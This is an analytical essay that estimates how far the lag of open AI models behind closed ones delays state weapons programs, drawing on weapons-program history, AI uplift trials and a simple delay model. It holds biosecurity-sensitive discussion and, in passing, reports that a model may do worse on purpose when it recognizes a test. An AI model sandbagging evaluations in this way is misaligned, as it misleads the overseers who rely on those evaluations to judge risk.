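Much of what state weapons programs had to learn was tacit knowledge. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it takes several forms. Some belongs to one person, who may not be aware of having it. Some belongs to a team, and no member could reproduce the team's work alone. Some is in an organization's habits. When managers split up a team, each member keeps their own knowledge, but the shared knowledge tends to disappear.

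Her main example is the Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan, which had to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had already developed. The plant received extensive written instructions and samples, but it took five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the original scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the Kazakh site then took three more years of experiments, and the plant's weapon differed from the Russian one.

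Experienced states can also lose knowledge. In the early 2000s, the United States had trouble resuming production of a foam material for its Trident missile warheads because specialists had retired since the Cold War. Eden and colleagues report that costs rose as the government tried to recover the process.

Secrecy made the loss of knowledge worse. A program hiding from inspectors has reason to divide the work among separate groups and limit who may talk to whom, but scientists learn fastest when they work closely together and compare results. The Soviet Union put its facilities far apart and placed representatives of the KGB, the Communist Party and the trade unions in each. Staff sometimes faked results. When one institute found a better way of working, others often did not hear of it.

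The Soviet program started about 20 years before the American one, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that it had achieved only about as much by the 1960s. Over the next two decades, the Soviet government put large amounts of money and many more people into the program but did not produce a weapon from genetically engineered agents.

More freedom was not enough to make a program work. The American program had first-rate scientists and no need to hide treaty violations, but it lacked unified management and never produced a biological weapon that suited the armed forces. In South Africa, the director of Project Coast, Wouter Basson, was free of political and military control and used that freedom to enrich himself. Iraq began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, then replaced them with members of the ruling party. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that organization, management, politics and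 money affect each other. She does not claim that one cause explains all these cases, and it is hard to find one.

Hymans, who reviewed the book for Eden and colleagues' roundtable, agrees with most of this but questions its definition of success. The book requires a tested weapon with a means of delivery that can cause mass casualties, and by that standard only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded. Hymans points out that South Africa made the assassination weapons its leaders had mainly asked for. He also notes that the anthrax accidentally released from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the town.

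Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the release was an accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. This is a fair point about definitions. But Hymans's example matters more for valuing a delay, because it suggests that a program can threaten very large numbers of people years before its generals are satisfied with it. The Soviet program also produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a *New York Times* report that Eden cites.

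Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, adds that the Soviet program had so many problems that it is a poor test of what genetic engineering could do for weapons. All the biological programs in the table call for the same caution, because they ended in the early 1990s, before most of the tools of modern biology existed. A well-run program today might move faster than any of them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new tools make much difference, because people have predicted since the 1980s that each one would make expertise unnecessary.

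### Eight bottlenecks

In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the job stage by stage, and by the end he had changed his mind. States face the same stages and a few more. The histories of nuclear and biological programs point to eight places where a program can get stuck:

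- Political decision: leaders have to start a program and keep supporting it. General Leslie Groves did much to secure that support for the Manhattan Project, but the American biological program had nobody in his role.
- People: a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons physicist, according to research from the 1990s that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites. Biologists who know one agent well have to learn much of the work again for another.
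- Materials: most analysts regard getting the uranium or plutonium as the hardest step toward a nuclear weapon. Of the 17 states on Hymans's list, only India had such material ready when it began. Biological materials have many peaceful uses and are easier to obtain.
- Facilities: a secret program often has to buy equipment from many suppliers, partly because of export controls, and the pieces may not work together.
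- Production at scale: the American and Soviet biological programs both ran into contamination that they sometimes could not overcome, and some agents failed partway through the process.
- Testing: American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea had built one or two nuclear weapons by the 1990s. The failed test of 2006 made clear that it had no working weapon.
- Delivery: a biological agent has to survive its own release, and the armed forces need a weapon they can aim and store. The gap between having an agent and having such a weapon is very large.
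- Concealment: hiding a program raises its cost, and it leads managers to choose staff for loyalty over skill.

A state can work on several of these at once, so the total time can be less than the sum of their times. For nuclear weapons, producing the material usually determines how long the program takes, while for biological weapons it is more often people and production. The parts also have to fit together at the end, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats as a separate barrier. Good technical advice does not shorten a political decision or a search for loyal staff.

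### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some researchers think this history has made people too confident. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, argues that AI safety assessments wrongly rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. If a task needs skills that nobody can put into words, a language model can't teach it. Brent and McKelvey think people can put the important skills into words.

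Part of their argument concerns the definition of tacit knowledge. They break it down into separate abilities, such as obtaining supplies or finding out why a step has failed, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author. A person or an AI model might be able to describe each of these abilities, and once an ability has been described, it is by definition no longer tacit.

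Brent and McKelvey's main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who carried out a bombing in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned what he needed mostly from the internet. He made the explosives himself, worked through repeated problems and kept notes meant to help others do the same. Brent and McKelvey judge this work easily more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory.

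The case shows that a determined amateur can finish a long technical project without a teacher, but it is weaker evidence that skill did not matter. Breivik wrote in his notes that following written instructions was not enough and that he had to make choices and solve problems as he went, which is how people gain tacit knowledge. He also worked with chemicals, which behave more predictably than living organisms, and he needed only one bomb. A single success is also little evidence of how often such attempts fail. The case is even less useful for understanding state programs, because states already employ trained people and struggle more with large-scale production and coordinating many teams.

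Brent and McKelvey also review efforts to write down how scientists construct pathogens, and they report dialogues with three AI models from 2024. They found that the models gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task involving poliovirus. This is evidence that a model can describe the task correctly, but laboratory trials with people can test more directly whether a reader could then carry it out.

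Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* that even perfect instructions only add to written knowledge. A user without experience can't tell whether the advice is right, and an expert still has to test it in the laboratory. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory work depends partly on muscle memory and the senses.

A story Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast Hear This Idea partly supports each side. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists thought were invented. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed that the trick was to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Anyone could have written that down in a sentence, as Brent and McKelvey would expect, but the British scientists still needed about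 a year of practice to get the same results.

In the other story, a Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one step in growing a virus. He succeeded there but could not repeat it at home. The scientists suspected a difference in the water. If they were right, he had the skill but lacked a fact about his own laboratory. No teacher or manual could have supplied that fact in advance, though good advice might have helped him look for the cause sooner.

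The five years at Stepnogorsk divide in a similar way. Better written guidance might have shortened the early period, when the staff were waiting for knowledge that their Russian colleagues already had. It would have helped less during the three years of experiments that followed, because nobody yet knew how the process would behave at that site. So where someone elsewhere already knows the answer, tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests. Brent and McKelvey have not shown that it is a weak barrier where a program has to find the answer by experiment.

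Brent and McKelvey's earlier version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), argues that AI can help skilled people as well as beginners. If so, their argument applies to states too. But one of the three models they tested was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights have been public since 2024. If a lack of written guidance was holding up state programs, they have been able to get some of that guidance in private for more than two years, and today's lag delays only what newer models add.

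## What AI speeds up, and what the newest model adds

Most uplift trials compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Few studies compare people who have the newest model with people who have one several months older. Valuing the lag requires this second comparison, because a state without the newest model can still use the older one.

### Novices at the computer and in the laboratory

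The largest gains so far come from work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical training and usually did one programming task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

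AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The study's main figure is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with them, so the novices were probably using them poorly.

AI gave no advantage on one set of tasks. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the part of the job where AI would have helped most. The evidence is weak because they had also accidentally left out some of the instructions. But if they are right, AI would save less time for a state's specialists, who already know the main papers in their field.

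The gains were much smaller in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants had no teacher and attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

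With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

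Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so better models do not explain why the gains on computer tasks were larger. Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2024 found no uplift either, but it had only eight participants, who did well on its basic tasks with or without AI.

Writing a plan is closer to the computer tests than to laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

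*Claude 4*, an online primer, reports that the control group, which used the internet, scored 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 times the control group's performance comes from these scores. Each score had a margin of 13 points, and the extremes of those margins would give ratios from about 1.3 to 6. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect, since a written plan doesn't show whether anyone could get the materials or do the laboratory work.

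A much larger planning study found less uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with or without an unreleased model. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material, so it provides little evidence about how a state builds a bomb.

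### Trials with trained scientists

A state's staff have more in common with scientists with doctorates than with novices, but no published laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift among experts. The available evidence is expert opinion and plans on paper, mostly from Anthropic. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that specialists will gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but not much new basic competence.

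Specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview said much the same. More than a dozen of them rated its uplift from 0 to 4, according to Anthropic's system card for the model, a technical report from April 2026. The median was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists reported that one session could replace weeks of reading across several disciplines. They thought the model helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may simply overlook mistakes outside their own field.

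By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. The company still thought the model was too weak at coming up with ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class specialists.

Its strongest evidence came from an exercise about protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to write a strategy. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease specialist.

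The average saving of 72.5 working days is about three and a half months, which is a lot if nothing else is holding a project up. But no team did the exercise without AI, so the figure is the graders' guess. No team used an older model either, and one such as Claude Mythos Preview might have saved nearly as much time.

AI was less useful for the physical side of weapons work. In another exercise with Claude Mythos 5, five three-person teams planned a biological attack. They reported that the model helped most with delivery and least with acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. The model also gave chemists with doctorates significant help, but could not solve their problems with scaling up production.

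All of this rests on the judgment of a few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later version, agrees that the model probably can't replace scarce specialists. But it notes that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry, and criticizes the company for not having outsiders check the conclusion.

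### New models against older ones

The closest thing to a test of the lag is a trial that Anthropic repeated with successive models. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible errors, each enough to make the procedure fail. The table also gives the models' scores on SecureBio's virology questions, on which experts averaged 22 percent. All the figures come from Anthropic's system cards.

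| Model | Released | Fatal errors per plan, out of 18 | Virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.6 | No comparable score |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6.6 | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4.3 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Not reported | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Not reported | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Not reported | 56% |

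Claude Mythos Preview came out about five months after Claude Opus 4.5, close to the usual estimates of the lag between closed and open models. Plans made with it averaged 1.3 fewer fatal errors than plans made with Opus 4.5, but plans made with Claude Opus 4.6, released in between, did worse than either. Much of the difference could be chance, because each group had only 10 to 12 people. The Opus 4.5 group could also spread its hours over four days instead of three. None of the plans would have worked as written, and the best plans made with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two fatal errors.

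Earlier results also suggest that a few months add little compared with having AI at all. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as their control group in Anthropic's trials of written protocols. Six months later, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. If both control groups scored 100 points, the older model would have added 82 points and the newer one another 15. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small, that no margins of error were published, and that a model may do worse on purpose when it recognizes a test.

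Scores on the virology questions rose unevenly across releases. The Opus models stayed between 47 and 50 percent from February to May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, from a more capable line of models, scored 9 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier, and Claude Mythos 5 later scored no higher than Mythos Preview. A lag of a few months could therefore keep a large improvement from a state, or almost none, depending on whether a jump like this happens during the lag.

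SecureBio also got mixed results when it tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model set a record on the virology questions, but on a test of very rare expert knowledge it scored 53 percent, against 56 percent for GPT-5.2 and 57 percent for GPT-5.4. The older models may not really have been better, because they refused about 16 percent of those questions and SecureBio left the refusals out of their scores. On three computer-based tasks, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 but did not get the best score on any of them.

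Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with early versions of GPT-5.5. Given some samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished study. SecureBio concluded that the model is probably of limited value to novices because it tends to give general direction and withhold practical detail, but that experienced people might still use it to plan sophisticated work. That would make it more useful to a state than a test of novices would suggest.

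Question-and-answer tests can also hide progress. Epoch AI found that models had quickly approached the top score on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Human reviewers may notice improvements that these tests miss. An outside panel judged Claude Mythos 5 better overall than Claude Mythos Preview, with more realistic answers and better criticism of its own work, although the two models scored almost the same on the virology questions.

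A newer model can also score worse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan using either the new Beam model or the older Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one unusual result distorted the averages. The developer concluded only that neither model gave novices material help.

Open models can probably now provide all the gains that the 2025 trials measured. LatchBio found Kimi K3, an open model, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on biological data analysis, and Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than every model in those trials. The lag still keeps state weapons programs from using the added capability of the best closed models of late 2026, but no published trial has measured how much that added capability helps a team of experts.

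### Which bottlenecks AI can shorten

AI already saves time on reading, planning, programming, data analysis and design. Zhang and colleagues found their largest effect on a programming task for designing biological material, where novices scored 78 percent with AI and 17 percent without it. Most of the other bottlenecks in a weapons program are at least partly physical or political.

| Part of the program | What AI can do |
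|---|---|
| Literature, planning, software, data analysis and design | Shorten the work now |
| Training staff and finding out why an experiment failed | Help with advice, but not replace practice |
| Experiments, production at scale and weapon tests | Perhaps shorten some of the work through automated laboratories |
| Getting materials and constructing facilities | Help with plans, but not supply the materials or do the construction |
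| Political decisions and finding loyal staff | Almost nothing |

Anterola and colleagues explain why help with the early stages may not get an attacker much further. If a weapon requires *k* stages and each succeeds with probability pᵢ once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing them all is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. If a planning stage succeeds 90 percent of the time and a production stage 5 percent, the chance of completing both is 4.5 percent. Perfect planning would raise it only to 5 percent, while doubling the chance of successful production would raise it to 9 percent.

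The formula underestimates the chances of an attacker who has several ways to complete a stage, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. It also fits a state less well than a terrorist cell, because a state can usually repeat a failed step, so a higher chance of success mostly reduces the number of attempts it needs. If AI raised the success rate of an experiment from 20 to 25 percent, the average number of attempts would fall from five to four. Four fatal errors in a plan might end a small plot but delay a state laboratory by only the weeks it needs to find and fix them.

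Automated laboratories could extend AI's help to physical work. Anterola and colleagues describe systems that guide scientists through smart glasses or control laboratory robots, as well as a medical project in which AI helped design 92 antibody-like molecules that researchers then tested successfully. They found no example of AI taking a weapon's development from start to finish, but they expect the physical barriers to weaken. A state could afford such equipment more easily than a terrorist could, but it would still have to buy and install the equipment, and robots can't make a culture grow faster than its biology allows.

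Producing uranium or plutonium is usually the slowest part of a nuclear program. AI might help a state design a plant for this or analyze the plant's faults, but none of these trials measured whether it does. The state would still have to build and run the plant.

### From a small trial to a national program

Results from novices could make AI look more useful to a state than it is, because novices gain from explanations that a specialist doesn't need. They could also make it look less useful, because novices waste good advice and fail to notice bad advice. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI ordered their first laboratory supplies sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to order the right ones. A specialist would catch more of these mistakes. In Anthropic's chemistry tests of Claude Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more out of the model.

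The trials with trained scientists are more relevant, but their participants worked alone or in small teams for a few days. A national program involves hundreds of people and lasts years, and many past programs lost time because managers punished people for reporting bad news or kept teams apart. None of these trials tested whether AI helps with such management problems. Developers have had little reason to test this, because state programs fall beyond the thresholds AI companies have set for biological risk, according to Anterola and colleagues.

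Most trials also use the wrong baseline for judging the lag. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, but a state today would start from the best open model it can download. A better trial would give some expert teams that open model and others the newest closed one, then record how long each team took to finish the same harmless laboratory project. The Beam trial came closest to this design by comparing its model with Kimi K3, but its participants were novices who worked for five hours and produced only a written plan.

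## How far an older model delays a program

No trial has measured how much longer a weapons program takes with an older model, but a simple calculation can set an upper limit on the delay. It compares two versions of the same program. The closed-model program uses the best closed model on every date, as a state could if open models had no lag. The open-model program uses the best open model, which is as good as the best closed model was some months earlier. The difference between their finishing dates is the delay the lag causes. The calculation leaves out theft, home-grown models and other substitutes, which could only shorten the delay.

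### A ceiling on the delay

Suppose the lag is always eight months. The open-model program then has in September the AI help that the closed-model program had in January. Its managers could do nothing for eight months and then copy the closed-model program's schedule. An open model of the right quality would be available at each step, so the program would finish exactly eight months behind. The managers don't have to sit idle for those eight months, so they should do at least that well. A constant lag can therefore delay the finish by at most the length of the lag.

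In symbols, let AI-assisted work proceed at speed v(t) with the best closed model and v(t − L) with the best open one, where L is the lag. If the work amounts to W, the two finishing times satisfy:

- Closed: ∫ v(t) dt = W, taken from 0 to T_closed
- Open: ∫ v(t) dt = W, taken from −L to T_open − L

The open integral starts earlier than the closed one and covers the same amount of work, so it can't end later. That means T_open − L is at most T_closed, so the delay is at most L.

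The ceiling holds regardless of how fast AI improves or how the AI-assisted work fits into the rest of the program. But it relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that the lag stays constant, that open models eventually gain every ability closed ones have, and that work started eight months later takes no longer.

### A worked example

The delay is usually shorter than the lag, because the program using the open model makes some progress in its first months. How much shorter depends on how quickly AI improves at the work. A convenient assumption is exponential growth, v(t) = e^(gt), where g is the growth rate per year. W is then the number of years the work would take if the closed model available on the first day never improved.

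*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, describes a similar problem with computers. It shows that if computing speed doubles every 18 months, a calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machine will finish sooner if the buyer waits for a faster one. A weapons program can change models partway through, so it gains nothing by waiting. But its early work on a slow model matters less than it seems, because later models can do the same work faster.

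By time t, the closed-model program has done (e^(gt) − 1)/g years' worth of work. The open-model program always works e^(gL) times more slowly. Setting each program's output equal to W and solving for t gives:

- T_closed = (1/g) ln(1 + gW)
- T_open = (1/g) ln(1 + gW e^(gL))
- Delay = (1/g) ln[(1 + gW e^(gL)) / (1 + gW)]

This example uses g = 0.7, which means the speed roughly doubles every year, and W = 3. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a weapons program.

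| Lag | Time to finish the AI-assisted work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 months | None |
| 4 months | 22.2 months | 2.8 months |
| 8 months | 25.2 months | 5.8 months |
| 12 months | 28.4 months | 9.0 months |

With an eight-month lag, the open-model program spends its first eight months on work that would take the closed-model program about 6.4 months at its starting speed. After that, it speeds up as the closed-model program did eight months earlier, but with this work already done. By the end, the closed-model program is about three times as fast as when it started, so it does the same amount of work in only 2.2 months. The open-model program can skip those 2.2 months, so it finishes 5.8 months after the closed-model program instead of eight.

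The delay depends a good deal on the growth rate, g. With the same work and an eight-month lag, the delay is 3.1 months if g is 0.2 and 7.0 months if g is 1.5. If AI stopped improving at the work, the older model would be just as good and the delay would be zero.

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which corresponds to a g of about 1.5. The report puts open models about 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. This is only a rough guide, because a model that can handle a task twice as long doesn't finish a project in half the time, especially one with many experiments. Anthropic's trials with biologists found small and uneven differences between successive models, which fits a low growth rate better.

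### Work that AI does not speed up

Most of a weapons program is work that AI barely helps with. Suppose this work takes eight years and can begin only once the AI-assisted part is finished. A program using the closed model then takes about 9.6 years. Lags of four, eight and twelve months still cause delays of 2.8, 5.8 and 9.0 months, but these are now only about 2, 5 and 8 percent of that time.

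If the eight years of other work run alongside the AI-assisted part, the delay is zero. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defines a task's total float as the time it can slip without moving the finish date. The AI-assisted work has more than six years of float, so an extra six or nine months would not delay the program.

| How the other work fits in | Delay from an eight-month lag |
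|---|---|
| Eight years, after the AI-assisted work | 5.8 months |
| Two years, before the AI-assisted work | 3.2 months |
| Two years, at the same time | 1.2 months |
| Eight years, at the same time | None |

The order matters because models keep improving while the other work goes on. If a state spends two years building a plant before it needs AI, both open and closed models will be about four times as fast by then. The AI-assisted work will take much less time, so using an older model will delay it less. The 5.8-month figure therefore depends on the AI-assisted work coming first.

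Nuclear programs probably belong near the bottom of the table, because a state can design a weapon during the longer job of producing uranium or plutonium. In a biological program, some research has to come before production, so a lag could delay the whole program.

A state can also reduce the delay by rearranging its work. Skroch, Wood and colleagues (2009) modeled a contest between a government building its first nuclear weapons and an opponent with limited means of interfering. The opponent chooses the actions that would delay the weapons most, knowing that the builder will see them and change its plans to finish as early as possible. A government that knew its AI was eight months old could likewise put more staff on the affected tasks or start them earlier. Calculations that hold the schedule fixed therefore tend to overstate the delay.

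### A lag that grows

If the lag grows during the program, relying on open models can delay the program by more than today's lag. The delay still can't exceed the longest lag reached before the work is done. Suppose the lag starts at eight months and grows by four months every year. With the same illustrative numbers, the delay is 10.8 months, and the lag has reached 18 months by the time the program finishes.

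Raschka found that the lag rises between major open releases and falls when a new one appears, so the public figures don't show steady growth of this kind. Mozilla estimates that the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If that continued, the lag would shrink. A program that lasts several years would go through many of these rises and falls, so its delay depends on the lag over the whole period of AI-assisted work.

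So far, open developers have stayed within months of the best public models, despite forecasts of a wider gap. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes the essay *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "far more divergence" between proprietary and open models. He reasoned that almost all the important new methods came from the leading laboratories, which had stopped publishing them.

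### An ability that only the newest model has

Some steps may be impossible with an older model, not merely slower. If the whole program is waiting for such a step, an eight-month lag delays the program by the full eight months instead of 5.8. The delay still can't exceed the lag, as long as an open model gains the ability eight months after the closed one.

If no open model ever gains the ability a weapons program needs, for instance because every developer decides to keep it out of published weights, the delay lasts until the state finds another way to do the work. The lag between closed and open models on other tasks can't be used to estimate how long that will take.

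A competitor that gets a new model a few months late loses only those months, even if the model lets it move its plans forward by more. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as writing that private access to the Astra model had raised productivity so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months. This seems to suggest that a model can be worth more than its head start, but Sottiaux was comparing his schedule with one made before the team had Astra. A competitor can move its own plans forward when it gets the model. Codex is also a software product, and software teams can use a better model almost immediately, while a weapons laboratory has more to do away from the computer.

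### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones, which could speed up progress and lengthen the lag. The research organization METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

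The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index rose by 90 percent. A constant g is therefore a simplification even for the recent past.

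Faster progress alone adds little to the delay. If g doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 and the lag stays at eight months, the delay rises only from 5.8 to 6.9 months. The closed model is then 2.5 times as fast as the open one, up from 1.6 times, but the open model still reaches the closed model's current speed in eight months.

The result changes if only closed models speed up. With g at 1.4 for closed models and still 0.7 for open ones, the delay is about 11 months, more than the original lag. The delay grows because the closed-model program now takes 14.1 months, while the open-model program still takes 25.2. The state using open models therefore gets its weapon no later than it would have without the acceleration.

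Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects laboratories to hold their best models back for longer because a public release requires safety filters, interfaces and legal work, which take effort away from research. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, also thinks the lead of internal models over open ones is probably widening, although the author works for a company that serves open models. A wider internal lead would leave open developers with older public models to learn from, but it would not necessarily lengthen their lag behind public closed models.

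Whitfill raises a good objection to the idea that the leader must pull away. If OpenAI builds several generations of models, each helping to train the next, a competitor could use the last one to train a successor without paying for the generations in between. This works only if the leader sells access to that last model and can't prevent its use for AI research. Patel suggests that public models might refuse such work.

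The largest possible effect comes from an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and compresses years of progress into months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used past data to estimate how much additional research effort speeds up progress. On their central estimates, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of AI taking over all the research, provided nothing else got in the way. An eight-month lag would then contain nearly seven years of progress at today's pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A weapons program that starts now would still be under way then.

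A weapons program should speed up less than an AI laboratory using the same model, because more of its work is physical. Chan and colleagues note that AI can test ideas for better AI quickly, while advances in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Even AI research has such limits. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double overall progress, partly because their experiments also need computing power. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), also expects overall progress to rise by less than its measures of researchers' output.

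Chan and colleagues also warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. If so, a lag of months could affect the balance of power between countries far more than when any one weapon is completed.

### Deadlines and programs near completion

An older model adds little time to a program that is almost finished. If the remaining AI-assisted work would take three months at the starting speed, it takes 2.8 months with the closed model and 4.2 with the open one. The delay is only 1.4 months, although that makes the remaining wait 50% longer. It may be even shorter, because the last stages are mostly physical work. A nuclear program with a breakout time of a few weeks may have almost no AI-assisted work left.

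A short delay can decide whether a weapon is ready for a war. If a program is equally likely to finish on any date in the five years before a war, a delay of 5.8 months has about a 10 percent chance of making the weapon miss the start of the war. If the possible finishing dates cover only the last year before the war, the chance is nearly 50 percent. So a delay matters most when the program is close to finishing and the war is close to starting, and governments often can't tell in advance whether that is the case. If Hymans is right that Iraq was not close to a bomb when the Gulf War began, a few months either way would have made no difference there.

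The average delay can be a poor guide. In *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015) treat the length of each task in a nuclear weapons project as uncertain, and judge interference by how much it lengthens the project on average. But a government facing a likely war would care more about the chance that the weapon is ready by a particular date.

Inspections can make the delay longer than the lag, because delayed work may run into a period when it has to stop. In the example with an eight-month lag, the closed-model program finishes its AI-assisted work after 19.4 months. Suppose inspectors arrive after 22 months, when the open-model program still has three months of work left, and it has to shut down for six months. It then finishes about 11 months late. If the inspectors find the program, it may never finish.

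### Small delays and large losses

Even a 5 percent delay can prevent many expected deaths. The hypothetical weapon that might kill a million people causes an expected 10,000 deaths a year, so a 5.8-month delay prevents about 4,800 expected deaths, however long the program takes.

The length of the program does matter to anyone who gives less weight to later harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) discounts benefits and harms over time in its model of when to release open weights. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 4,800 deaths averted at the end of a program of nearly ten years count as about 3,600 today. Many people would reject any discounting of lives. Commey also counts irreversible losses separately and leaves the user to decide how much weight to give a catastrophe.

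The figure of 4,800 also depends on the danger ending on the same date whether or not the weapon is late. If a state would keep the weapon for 30 years from whenever it was finished, a delay would move the danger later without shortening it. The delay could still save lives if the program might be abandoned in the meantime. With a 3 percent chance of abandonment each year, an extra 5.8 months prevents about 1.4 percent of the weapons that would otherwise be finished. Each weapon would cause an expected 300,000 deaths over 30 years, so the delay would save about 4,300 lives on average, close to the original figure.

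All these numbers depend on the AI-assisted work being on the critical path. If the chance of that is only one in four, and there is no delay otherwise, the 4,800 falls to 1,200.

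## How states can wait or find another route

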